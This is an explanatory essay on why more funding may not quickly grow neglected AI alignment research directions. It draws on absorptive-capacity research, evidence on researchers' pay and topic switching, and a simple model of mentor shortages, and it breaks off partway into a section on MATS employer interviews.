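# Why money alone may not speed up neglected AI alignment research

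## What does it mean for a research direction to be unable to absorb more money?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check everything they do. It is a loose collection of research directions, each a family of related questions and methods. Interpretability, for example, is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it works. Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on when and why people can trust an AI system to pursue intended goals. A neglected direction is one with few researchers and little funding compared with the others. There can be a good reason for the neglect, since the work may be unpromising.

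A small, neglected research direction may have little use for more money, even though philanthropists have had much more to offer since 2024. Suppose only four people in the world know how to do a certain kind of research well. A funder who multiplies their budget by ten can pay them more, buy them computing time and hire assistants, but can't train a fifth such person by the end of the month. People who study firms, foreign aid and charities have all encountered versions of this problem.

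### Earlier uses of the idea

In management research, *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) used its title phrase for a firm's ability to see the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. Cohen and Levinthal argued that what a firm can learn depends mostly on what its people already know. They cited a psychology experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because the Pascal students understood the concepts behind the commands.

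A firm can therefore only partly buy this ability by hiring experts. New technical staff need competent colleagues who know the firm's problems and routines, and Cohen and Levinthal cite findings that newcomers take considerable time to fit in. They also describe a trap they call "lockout". A firm that skips early investment in a fast-moving field lacks the knowledge to notice when the field starts to matter, so it keeps not investing, and entry becomes more expensive because it has so little to build on. Their argument is about companies, but it applies fairly well to research directions, which also need insiders to train newcomers. A funder who never learned the subject may likewise be slow to see its value.

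Development economists ask how much aid a country can use well. Clemens and Radelet (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, took up the question when the United States was planning a programme of up to $5 billion a year for perhaps 20 poor countries. They write that most aid workers who speak of absorptive capacity have in mind that aid raises demand for something scarce and necessary. For example, a programme to deliver medicines stalls if the country has too few refrigerated warehouses, roads or nurses, however many medicines the donor pays for.

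Clemens and Radelet also looked at statistical studies that had found diminishing returns to aid. In most of these, the effect of one more dollar on economic growth fell to zero when aid reached between 15 and 45 per cent of a country's GDP. They called this the saturation point and warned against using it as a target, since the last dollar given would add no growth. A country reaches its absorptive capacity earlier, when the return on additional aid falls to the lowest level the donor will accept. One sensible choice for that level is the return the same money would earn in another country.

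The definition does not depend on the saturation figures, which are weak evidence. Barder (2006) pointed out in *Are the planned increases in aid too much of a good thing?* that they are extrapolated from aid levels well below the supposed limit, and that they rest on the assumption that donors will keep giving aid in the same way.

Charity evaluators have a similar idea, framed from the donor's side. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, asks whether a charity has "room for more funding", meaning what an additional donation would achieve. Neither an excellent record nor great need is enough to show that more money would help. GiveWell argued that Smile Train, a surgery charity, had plenty of money but too few skilled surgeons for its main programme. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the need was dire, but many of the worst obstacles were logistical, and GiveWell could not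 tell whether the relief effort could use more donations.

To find out what more money would do, GiveWell asks charities how they would use several levels of funding and later compares the answers with what they did. It puts little trust in earmarking, where a donor restricts a gift to one programme. A charity that cannot or does not want to expand that programme can shift its unrestricted money elsewhere, leaving the programme with no more money than before. Similarly, a grant to a research laboratory for a neglected direction may free the laboratory's own money for more popular work.

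### A definition with a curve and a bar

The aid definition is the most useful starting point for research. A research direction's absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money it can turn into useful work within a given time before further money would bring a higher return elsewhere.

The marginal return, *r*(*x*, *t*), is the extra useful research that the last dollar produces when a direction receives *x* extra dollars in period *t*. The funding bar, *b*, is the lowest expected return at which a funder will still make a grant. A funder who chooses well sets the bar at what the money would produce in its next-best use. If *r* falls steadily as *x* grows, the direction's capacity in that period is the amount *x*\* at which *r*(*x*\*, *t*) = *b*. If even the first extra dollar produces less than *b*, capacity is zero.

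An invented example shows how much depends on *b* and *t*. Its numbers are in units of useful research per extra million dollars a year.

| | 1st million | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the first year | 10 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| In the fourth year, after training new researchers | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

In the first year, a funder with a bar of 5 should give this direction an extra $2 million, one with a bar of 3 should give $3 million, and one with a bar of 8 should give $1 million. All three can describe the direction accurately and still disagree about whether it is "full". By the fourth year, the funder with a bar of 5 can usefully give $4 million. So anyone who claims that a direction cannot absorb more money needs to specify the bar and the period.

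The amount of money a field can use may grow over time, as it did for HIV programmes. According to Barder, donors spent about $50 million a year on HIV/AIDS in 1987, when poor countries had few doctors or nurses who could diagnose and treat the disease. Spending rose to $300 million in 1996 and about $8.9 billion in 2006, roughly 180 times the 1987 figure, as governments built up the skills to use it. These countries could not have used such sums in 1987, but the limit was not permanent. The growth took two decades, however, and total spending does not show how well the last billion dollars worked. Clemens and Radelet (2005), in *The Millennium Challenge Account*, likewise found that the countries with the best record of using aid had received steady, moderately large commitments for decades, and they thought a short burst of money was unlikely to achieve the same result.

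A research direction can waste money without having reached its capacity limit. Barder separates costs that reduce the value of all aid equally from costs that grow faster than the aid does, and only the second kind makes returns fall as aid increases. Suppose half the projects in a research direction fail. This lowers the average return, but if projects funded by the next million dollars would fail at the same rate as those funded by the last, the failures are not evidence that the direction has reached its limit.

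Diminishing returns are also an assumption, and it may not hold for a very small research direction. Three researchers who can check one another's work might achieve more than three times what one isolated researcher does, so returns could rise before they fall. In that case, a small first grant would produce disappointing results and lead the funder to underestimate what a larger one would do.

### Where the limit lies

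The research direction itself can limit how much money it can use. It may have too few people able to do the work, too few problems that an outsider could pick up, or no tools for testing ideas. More funding for every organisation working on it will not help much until that changes.

The limit can also lie in an organisation. A laboratory whose director already supervises everyone has a management problem, and another laboratory with a spare manager might make good use of the same recruits. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, by the head of that work at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, notes that organisations need time to expand, hire and plan. It concludes that money now is worth more to them than money in two years.

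Finally, the funder itself may have too little capacity. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is its own staff time. In foreign aid, Clemens and Radelet described recipient governments that hosted hundreds of donor missions a year, each taking up the time of their most able officials. The donors' own procedures sometimes caused what they took for a recipient's inability to use money. This kind of limit can ease quickly. Coefficient Giving has cut the number of approvals a typical grant needs. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, it agreed to an initial $10 million for his institute, which would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Fast approval does not show whether this research direction will attract enough mathematicians or offer them good problems.

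### Three explanations for a small budget

A direction that receives $2 million a year may already have reached its capacity, even if others receive fifty times as much. The work can be valuable and the first grants can have earned a high return, but further grants achieve much less once nobody suitable is left to hire or nobody can say what a new person should work on.

Alternatively, the direction's marginal returns may stay above funders' bar for many more millions, but funders underestimate those returns or have never looked into them. This is misallocation, meaning that moving money from one direction to another would produce more valuable research. Lockout can cause it even when no one is careless, because funders who know little about a subject miss the early signs that it is going well and so see no reason to learn more.

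The remaining possibility is that the research would do little to make AI systems safer, even if good people are ready to start and have clear problems and working tools. More money would then fund competent papers that few people need.

More than one of these can be true of the same direction. Funders might badly underrate a direction that could use only another $1 million, in which case their mistake prevents only the work that $1 million would have paid for. Misjudgement can also create a capacity limit. If funders ignore a direction for ten years, few people train in it, and when the funders change their minds they find hardly anyone to pay. Researchers in a small direction have an obvious reason to blame the funders' judgement, just as the funders do to blame the direction. The size of the budget can't settle their disagreement, because it would be small whichever explanation was true.

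### How much money there is

The question has become pressing because funding has grown so quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Most of the other figures below are rough estimates, and those for 2026 are partly projections.

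| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience grants | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders together | $30 million | $50 million |

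That makes about $500 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting because funders also give to one another. The 2024 total was probably below $340 million, since Coefficient Giving supplied more than half of it. Only part of this money pays for alignment research, and the totals are a poor guide to any single direction. In 2026, Coefficient Giving made a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation that will work on rigorous alignment research. That one grant is almost as large as everything Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2024. Coefficient Giving still turns down good proposals, as a funder with a high bar should.

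Much larger sums may follow. AI resilience is one of three programmes at the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and life sciences is another, so the foundation's total giving is a poor guide to what alignment will receive. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the combined value of the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledged shares and its matching gifts at about $144 billion on 23 November. The seven founders have separately pledged 80 per cent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, though the company's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

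Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. One per cent of the $144 billion would be about $1.4 billion, comparable to the total Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026. The money will also take time to arrive, since many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The charitable fund has announced no timetable.

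The money could also shrink before it arrives. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that the field's established donors are also heavily exposed to AI. In such a crash, most sources of funding would fall together. The remaining funders would have to be more selective, and a direction that could have absorbed another $4 million a year might have room for only $1 million, even with the same researchers working on the same problems.

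## What does extra money buy when researchers are scarce?

Most of a research budget usually goes on pay. If a funder doubles the budget of a research direction with 20 researchers, the extra money can go toward hiring more researchers or raising the pay of the existing 20. The split depends on how many suitable people higher pay would attract. If it would attract few, most of the money goes to existing staff.

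### Pay and headcount

Suppose for simplicity that pay is the only expense. Total spending, *S*, is then average pay, *w*, times the number of researchers, *N*. Suppose also that each 1 per cent rise in pay brings in *e* per cent more researchers, where *e* is the supply elasticity. Then *N* = *A* × *w*ᵉ, where *A* is a constant that reflects how many people could do the work, and so *S* = *A* × *w*¹⁺ᵉ. Pay is therefore proportional to *S* raised to the power 1/(1 + *e*), and the number of researchers is proportional to *S* raised to the power *e*/(1 + *e*).

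In the invented example below, a research direction starts with 20 researchers, each paid $150,000 a year, and a funder doubles the direction's budget from $3 million to $6 million a year.

| Supply elasticity | Researchers afterwards | Average pay afterwards | Extra spending per added researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $300,000 | nobody added |
| 0.2 | 22.4 | $267,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1 | 28.3 | $212,000 | $362,000 |
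| 2 | 31.7 | $189,000 | $255,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.2, headcount rises by about 12 per cent and pay by about 78 per cent. Each added researcher costs $1.2 million a year, though average pay is $267,000, because the higher pay that attracts newcomers also goes to everyone already there. About $2.3 million of the extra $3 million goes to the original 20 researchers. With an elasticity of 2, headcount rises by about 59 per cent and pay by about 26 per cent.

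A funder could offer the higher rate only to newcomers. That may work for a fellowship that helps people enter the field. But a group that pays its newest member far more than the person training them will probably have trouble keeping the trainer.

New researchers also need things that money can't buy quickly, such as a mentor, an experienced researcher who teaches them the work through close supervision. Suppose output is the square root of *N* × *M*, where *M* is the number of mentors. Doubling both researchers and mentors doubles output. But if the number of mentors stays fixed, 12 per cent more researchers produce only about 6 per cent more output, and 59 per cent more researchers produce about 26 per cent more. Even if any number of researchers would join at current pay, doubling the budget would raise output by only 41 per cent.

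The funding bar applies to the last dollar, which achieves one-twelfth as much as the average dollar if the elasticity is 0.2 and the number of mentors is fixed. So a direction whose average return is twelve times the bar would still not justify more funding. The square root is only a convenient assumption, and the last dollar would achieve more in a direction whose newcomers need little supervision.

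### What happened to American scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in US government research spending. Most research spending goes to salaries, and Goolsbee argued that the supply of research workers is quite inelastic, so much of any increase would end up as higher pay. To test this, Goolsbee checked whether the pay of scientists and engineers moved with federal research spending over time, using wages from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey.

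The clearest example is the defence build-up of the early 1980s, when federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (Romer, 2001) reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on Virginia Postrel's website. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation. But other parts of the build-up may have contributed, because governments that fund more weapons research also tend to buy more weapons, and manufacturers need engineers too.

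These figures alone don't determine the supply elasticity, because the estimate depends on what share of physicists federal research money paid for. If it had paid for all of them, an 11 per cent rise in spending and a 6.2 per cent rise in pay would imply an elasticity of about 0.7. If it had paid for only half, total spending on physicists would have risen by about 5.5 per cent, all of it would have gone into pay, and the elasticity would be roughly zero.

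Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well government research funding works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because the funding also raises researchers' pay. Even after that correction, the funding still produces a good deal of research. But the estimate is for established professions with thousands of members and regular training routes. In a research direction with a few dozen people, the number of researchers may respond less to higher pay in the short run, because nobody is already training the next group.

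### Paying for supply instead of demand

Romer used Goolsbee's results in a broader argument about government policy. Governments that want more innovation often give firms tax credits or grants for research. A single firm could use this money to hire more scientists, but if the country has a fixed number of scientists, the firms can't all hire more. They bid up salaries until the raises use up the subsidy, and the country does no more research than before.

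When researchers are scarce, a grant may add nothing to research even if every dollar of it adds a dollar to research spending. This problem is different from that of a grant replacing money the recipient would have spent anyway.

Romer thought the supply of scientists was nearly fixed partly because students and universities were slow to respond to pay. When an assistant asked 60 leading graduate departments in science and engineering for information, including what their graduates earned, none sent figures on the distribution of salaries. Seven of ten business schools included salary information with their application packets. Universities also had reasons not to expand science teaching when students wanted more of it. Among white students, 12 per cent of those entering college planned to major in natural sciences and 9 per cent in engineering, but only 8 and 5 per cent of those graduating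 had done so. Romer blamed this partly on harsh grading. At 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in a set of second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, against 85 per cent in comparable English courses.

Romer therefore proposed paying directly to increase the supply of scientists and engineers. The government could give universities training grants tied to the share of their students who graduate in science or engineering. It could also create a new kind of graduate fellowship and fund exams that give employers an objective measure of what science graduates know.

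In alignment, a funder could do the equivalent by paying for people's first year in a neglected direction and publishing the salaries of later jobs there, instead of giving every existing group a larger salary budget. Newcomers still need someone to teach them, so this helps less where mentors are the main shortage.

The assumption of a fixed supply of researchers fits a whole country better than a small research direction. A direction with 20 researchers needs only 20 more to double, and neighbouring fields have many thousands of mathematicians, computer scientists and machine-learning engineers. Its supply elasticity depends on how many of them are willing to change topic and how well they work after changing.

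### The price of a change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has run something close to this experiment for years. Scientists can propose their own projects or answer a "request for applications", which sets aside money for topics the NIH has chosen, often to fill gaps in what it funds. Thomas Insel, while director of the NIH's mental health institute, listed opening up relatively neglected fields as one purpose of these requests.

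In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied which scientists responded. An algorithm measured how close each request was to each scientist's earlier publications by comparing their text, giving more weight to shared topics that are rare elsewhere. The requests also offered different amounts of money. Some scientists applied for topics far from their own work, and others turned down large sums for topics close to it, so Myers could estimate how much money makes up for a given distance. The model also accounted for competition, since scientists have less reason to apply when they expect many rivals.

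Getting a scientist to accept a topic one standard deviation less similar to their earlier work took a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year and called the change in direction "qualitatively small". In one of Myers's examples, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a close next project, and developing a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses would be a distant one. These two possible projects are only about two standard deviations apart.

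Scientists were far more likely to apply if their work was already very similar to what a request for applications sought. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. More money attracted more applicants, but it mattered much less than similarity.

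The fourfold figure probably doesn't apply to alignment. It refers to a grant for a whole laboratory, not to a salary. Part of the cost of changing topic in biomedicine is equipment, and single items often cost more than $100,000, while a mathematician who turns to alignment theory may need little more than time to read. The NIH also tends to choose topics that scientists have avoided, so some of the money may compensate them for working on problems they find dull or unpromising, rather than for moving away from their current work. But a neglected alignment direction could well have the same drawback. It seems safer to take from Myers only the general pattern that scientists' interest falls quickly as topics get further from their current work, even when the money is good.

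A small research direction therefore has far fewer potential recruits than a count of mathematicians or engineers suggests. A funder would probably do better to find the few people whose current work is already close to that direction than to advertise a large sum to everyone. Myers also found evidence that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover the extra cost.

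### How people do after they switch

A grant can persuade someone to change topic without making them good at the new one. In a 2025 *Nature* study of millions of scientific papers and patents, Hill and colleagues found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their earlier work. They called this the "pivot penalty".

People whose old projects are failing have more reason to change topic, which could produce the same pattern even if changing did no harm. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that drew researchers into new topics regardless of how well their old work was going, and found the penalty there too. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting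 enough. The reviewer also raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish.

Citations are an especially poor measure of work in a neglected research direction, because few researchers are there to cite it. A physicist who moves into alignment theory might do excellent work and be cited much less than before. But the proposed reasons for the penalty would still apply to alignment. Researchers build up expertise, a reputation and a network of colleagues in their old field, and much of this is less useful in a new one.

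These costs should be smaller for people at the start of their careers, who have less to leave behind. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with all 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large US research university between 2013 and 2023. It used the text of published research to measure how far each applicant's last degree was from the PhD in subject. It compared applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds who had applied to the same programme in the same year.

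More than a third of applicants wanted to change field. The average change was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower chance of admission, about the same as an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Field-changers who enrolled also finished more slowly: at any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7 per cent lower. However, they published about as much as other students and received citations about as often. They were no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the study gives little support to the hope that outsiders are a high-risk, high-reward choice.

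Those costs are modest for someone recruiting into a small direction. A funder might budget for a few extra months of a student's time. Having a recommender who already publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty, although this result was statistically significant on only two of Xiang and colleagues' three measures of distance. If the result holds, a very small direction has a disadvantage that money doesn't fix, because it has few people who can write such letters.

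Frequent changes of topic may be different. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng and colleagues (2019) found that highly productive scientists change topic less than others in the first dozen years of their careers, and more later. They note that low productivity could be a cause of the early switching rather than a result, since people may leave areas where they find it hard to get anything done.

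The pivot penalty can also shrink or reverse when a whole field changes. After 2012, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, displaced older statistical methods in machine learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before this shift. Those who stayed close to their earlier work continued to publish more papers than colleagues who moved further, but after the shift their papers had less impact.

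Scientists who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, were slower to adapt to deep learning. Funders would most like to recruit researchers with strong records into a neglected direction, and these results suggest those researchers may also be the hardest to move. However, deep learning turned out to be the future of its field, and Bao and colleagues limit their claims to that kind of rapid shift. Researchers who move into a neglected alignment direction today risk it staying neglected.

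### When a grant only moves people around

A well-funded group may also recruit from other alignment groups, not just from outside the field. If it raises pay, other groups must match it or lose people, even if they have received no grant. Goolsbee similarly argued that government funding raises the pay of scientists and engineers, which makes research more expensive for American firms that get no government money and so crowds out some of their work.

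Suppose two groups have five researchers and two mentors each, and that output is again the square root of researchers times mentors. Each group produces about 3.2 units, for a total of about 6.3. A grant then allows the first group to hire three researchers from the second. The first group's output rises 26 per cent to 4, which will look very good in its next report to the funder. But the second group's output falls to 2, so the field's total output drops slightly, from 6.3 to 6.

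The same move can help if mentors were unevenly spread beforehand. If the first group has four mentors and the second has one, moving the three researchers raises the first group's output by the same 26 per cent, but total output now rises by about 5 per cent. The funded group's results look equally good in both cases, so the funder can't distinguish the cases from those results alone. The funder would also need to ask where the new staff came from and what happened to the work they left.

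Romer considered the argument that government grants could be worthwhile even if they add no scientists, provided officials are better than the market at choosing where scientists should work. He thought that even the programmes' strongest supporters hesitated to claim that officials were. A philanthropist who funds a neglected direction has to claim something similar, that some people would do more good there than where they are now. That is easier to believe of a researcher who leaves a job improving online advertisements than of one who leaves another small alignment group.

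Some evidence also suggests that large employers can leave too few researchers for new organisations. *Defensive Hiring* reports that, across 281 industries, fewer new firms started up where established firms spent more on research, especially where higher pay attracted fewer additional researchers. This is only a correlation, and industries that require heavy research spending may be hard to enter for other reasons. Alignment organisations are also less likely than firms to want to keep rivals out, but a large one could do so unintentionally. Resolution, the new organisation that received $160 million, acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing with other organisations for the same people.

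### When higher pay is worth it

Higher pay can be useful even when it attracts nobody, if it stops people from leaving. A funder might double a direction's budget and still find 20 researchers there a year later. If AI companies had been offering those researchers much more, some would have left without the raise. The funder could miss this effect by comparing the headcount with last year's rather than with the number who would have stayed at the old pay.

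The model can include this by making the number of researchers depend on their pay relative to what AI companies offer. Suppose the companies double their offers and the direction's pay stays the same. About 3 of the 20 researchers would leave if the elasticity is 0.2, and 15 would leave if it is 2. In the second case, doubling the budget to keep them could be an excellent use of money.

Higher pay could attract almost nobody and still prevent a mass departure, but that combination needs an explanation. One possibility is that leaving alignment research is easier than joining it, which seems plausible. Someone who trains neural networks for a safety group could probably start at an AI company within weeks, while an engineer who moves the other way may need a year to learn which questions matter. Raising pay would then help more with keeping researchers than with recruiting new ones. The benefit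 of keeping them also depends on what they would do after leaving, since some would continue alignment research at the company.

Money can also buy computing power and specialised equipment, which may be easy to get when researchers are not. Romer argued that a funder who wants more equipment should pay for it directly. Equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of research spending in American universities in the 1990s, so subsidising all research was an expensive way to get more of it. Computing can be a much larger share of the cost of experimental work on AI. A research direction that is short of computing power might therefore use a large grant well without hiring anyone, while a group of theorists would find that harder.

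The most important reply is that the supply of researchers responds more over years than over months. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates a year in natural sciences and engineering until the mid-1980s and 19,000 in 1995. Between 1986 and 1995, the annual number going to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to foreign students rose from about 4,500 to 9,000. Romer saw this contrast as a sign that American undergraduate education was the bottleneck. It also suggests that an alignment funder who can recruit internationally and help with visas faces a more elastic supply than one who recruits in a single country.

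The growth also created a problem, as job prospects for people with new doctorates generally got worse in the 1990s. Training takes years, so students who enter when money is plentiful may finish after it has gone, and those who suspect this may not enter. A funder who promises support for five years is therefore likely to attract more entrants than one who offers the same annual sum for one year.

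The delay also affects how quickly a funder should raise pay. Suppose the elasticity is 0.2 in the first year and 2 after five years. If the funder doubles the budget at once and spends all of it, average pay jumps to $267,000. Five years later, the same $6 million could pay almost 32 researchers $189,000 each. But salaries are hard to cut, and if they stay at $267,000, the budget will still cover only 22 people.

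## How does a shortage of mentors limit growth?

Higher salaries can attract newcomers to a neglected research direction, but each mentor can teach only a few of them at a time. Future mentors come from today's trainees, so starting with very few mentors limits how fast the direction can grow, even when it has plenty of money.

### What papers leave out

A paper presents a question that turned out to have an answer, and usually omits the questions its authors rejected, their far too ambitious first plan, and the month they lost on a method that didn't work. A newcomer who has read everything on a topic may notice that nobody has published on some obvious idea, but can't tell from the papers whether nobody has thought of it or several people tried it and gave up without writing about it. Someone who has worked in the area for years often knows which.

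A mentor also helps to narrow a question. Suppose a trainee in interpretability wants to know how a language model represents what other people believe. The mentor might suggest starting with one type of sentence in a small model, agree with the trainee on a result that would show the idea is wrong, and tell them to stop if they have found nothing after three weeks. After several projects like this, the trainee begins to make such decisions alone. Researchers call this research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and notice early when a line of work is failing. In interviews by MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, employers described it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach.

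Mentors also provide credibility. When MATS surveyed its former fellows in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Only 123 people answered, and they were probably the more successful ones. Still, some of these benefits, such as connections and references, would be hard to get from even a good textbook.

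### A model with four mentors

If a research direction has four mentors and each trains three people for three years, it produces 12 trainees. If a quarter of them then become mentors, the direction has seven mentors, 1.75 times as many as before.

More generally, let each mentor train *k* people over a period of *T* years. A share *p* of the trainees become mentors, and a share *d* of the existing mentors leave by the end of the period. The number of mentors, *M*, then changes like this:

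*M*(*t* + *T*) = *M*(*t*) × (1 + *kp* − *d*)

In the example, *k* is 3, *p* is 0.25, *d* is zero and *T* is 3, so the number of mentors grows by a factor of 1.75 every three years, or about 20 per cent a year. At that rate it doubles in a little under four years and takes about 12 years to go from 4 to 40.

The formula has no term for the budget, so doubling everyone's pay doesn't affect growth unless it changes one of these quantities or brings in mentors from elsewhere. The table shows the effect each change would have.

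| Change to the example | Growth in mentors per year | Mentors after nine years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 21 |
| Each mentor trains four people | 26% | 32 |
| Each mentor trains four people, but only 15% become mentors | 17% | 16 |
| A third of trainees become mentors | 26% | 32 |
| Training takes two years | 32% | 50 |
| A quarter of mentors leave every three years | 14% | 14 |
| One mentor joins from outside every three years | 24% on average | 27 |

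Money can pay for staff to do some of a mentor's other work, so that each mentor can take more trainees. MATS employs research managers for this purpose. One of them writes in *What I like about MATS and research management* that mentors by default meet each fellow for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research. The manager helps with everything else, from career plans to conflicts with colleagues. But adding a fourth trainee is useful only if it doesn't harm the other three's training too much. If the share of trainees who become mentors falls below about 19 per cent, the research direction grows more slowly than it did with three trainees per mentor.

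Secure jobs at the end of training would probably increase the share of trainees who become mentors, and better pay may keep existing mentors from leaving. Training time looks harder to shorten, because trainees learn partly by seeing how their own choice of question works out, which takes at least as long as the project.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a neglected alignment direction, and the figure of a quarter is invented. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Many of those people supervise nobody, so the share who have become mentors must be lower, and the share who became mentors in the direction where they trained must be lower still.

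Even the hopeful rows show less growth than some people's plans for the field require. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses making AI safety 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. A tenfold increase would take growth of 33 per cent a year. In the model, each mentor would have to train four people every three years, and more than a third of those trainees would have to become mentors.

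### When one of the four leaves

Suppose an AI company hires one of the four mentors at the start, and the other three have no time for extra trainees. Three years later, the direction has on average 5.25 mentors instead of seven. It remains a quarter smaller than it would have been, a delay of about a year and a half. If the mentor leaves halfway through the training period, three trainees also have to find another supervisor or finish on their own.

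Averages are a poor guide with so few people. If each trainee independently has a one-in-four chance of becoming a mentor, there is a 3 per cent chance that none of the 12 does. With nine trainees the chance is 8 per cent, and a direction with a single mentor and three trainees has a 42 per cent chance of producing no new mentor in three years. A direction can also shrink while still training people. If each mentor trains three people every three years and only one in 12 trainees becomes a mentor, the number of mentors falls when more than a quarter of them leave in that time.

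Agent foundations, a branch of alignment theory that studies idealised decision-makers mathematically, may have lost more than half its staff when one institute changed its plans, at a time when technical AI safety as a whole was growing quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists four organisations that worked mainly on agent foundations, with about 18 staff between them. The largest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had ten, and the others had five, two and one. The paper lists the institute as having stopped this work in 2024, and lists it again as a new advocacy group. The staff numbers are rough guesses from websites and LinkedIn, and they omit people who work alone or in university departments.

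### Why groups grow from the inside

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's existing managers similarly limit how fast it can expand. Planning an expansion takes the attention of people who know the firm and are used to working together, and managers hired from outside get this experience only by working with the existing ones. As in the mentor model, the limit applies to the speed of growth, not the final size, because the new managers eventually have the time and experience to plan the next expansion.

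Training new people also reduces a team's current output. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the people who understand the project have to stop and teach the newcomers. A bigger team also has to communicate more, since four people form six pairs and 12 people form 66.

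In the four-mentor example, suppose a mentor working alone produces one unit of research a year, and each trainee takes up 15 per cent of a mentor's time. Trainees each produce nothing in their first year, 0.3 units in the second and 0.6 in the third. Without trainees, the direction produces four units every year. With 12 trainees, it produces 2.2 units in the first year, 5.8 in the second and 9.4 in the third. A funder who checked after a year would find that the budget had grown and the number of people had quadrupled, but research output had fallen by 45 per cent. Total output only catches up at the end of the second year, so a funder who thinks the research must be finished by then has no reason to pay for training.

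Brooks was writing about single projects whose parts had to fit together by a deadline. Most research directions can split into separate questions, so adding people should create less coordination work, but someone still has to teach the newcomers.

Charlie Steiner applied similar reasoning to alignment in *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021). New organisations need founders whom funders trust, and researchers mostly earn that trust by doing good work inside an existing organisation. Groups therefore multiply when people join a growing organisation, build a record there and leave to start another. An organisation can't speed this up much by hiring faster, because new staff without such a record need supervision from someone who has one. Steiner concluded that groups should grow before the need is urgent, because the field's later size depends on how much it grows now.

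Steiner also saw that people who run training programmes get less of their own research done, and proposed funding specifically for training. A general grant gives them little reason to give up that research. A senior researcher with an extra $300,000 and a paper to finish may well hire an experienced engineer instead of two students, which may be the better choice for the paper.

When part of a group leaves to start another, the research direction keeps its mentors, but both groups may be too small. In the comments on Kidd's article, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said that founders constantly have to make hard judgements with no real mentor to defer to, and he thought most attempts to found organisations in one branch of interpretability were doomed. Kidd replied that Nanda himself had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when MATS first approached him, and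 had since become one of the field's most influential mentors. That is only one case, and a memorable one, but it suggests that some people can start mentoring long before the three years in the model are over.

### What employers told MATS

The best-known evidence that alignment is short of mentors comes from MATS. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 people for the programme, mostly founders, team leads and hiring managers. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and funders. MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field.

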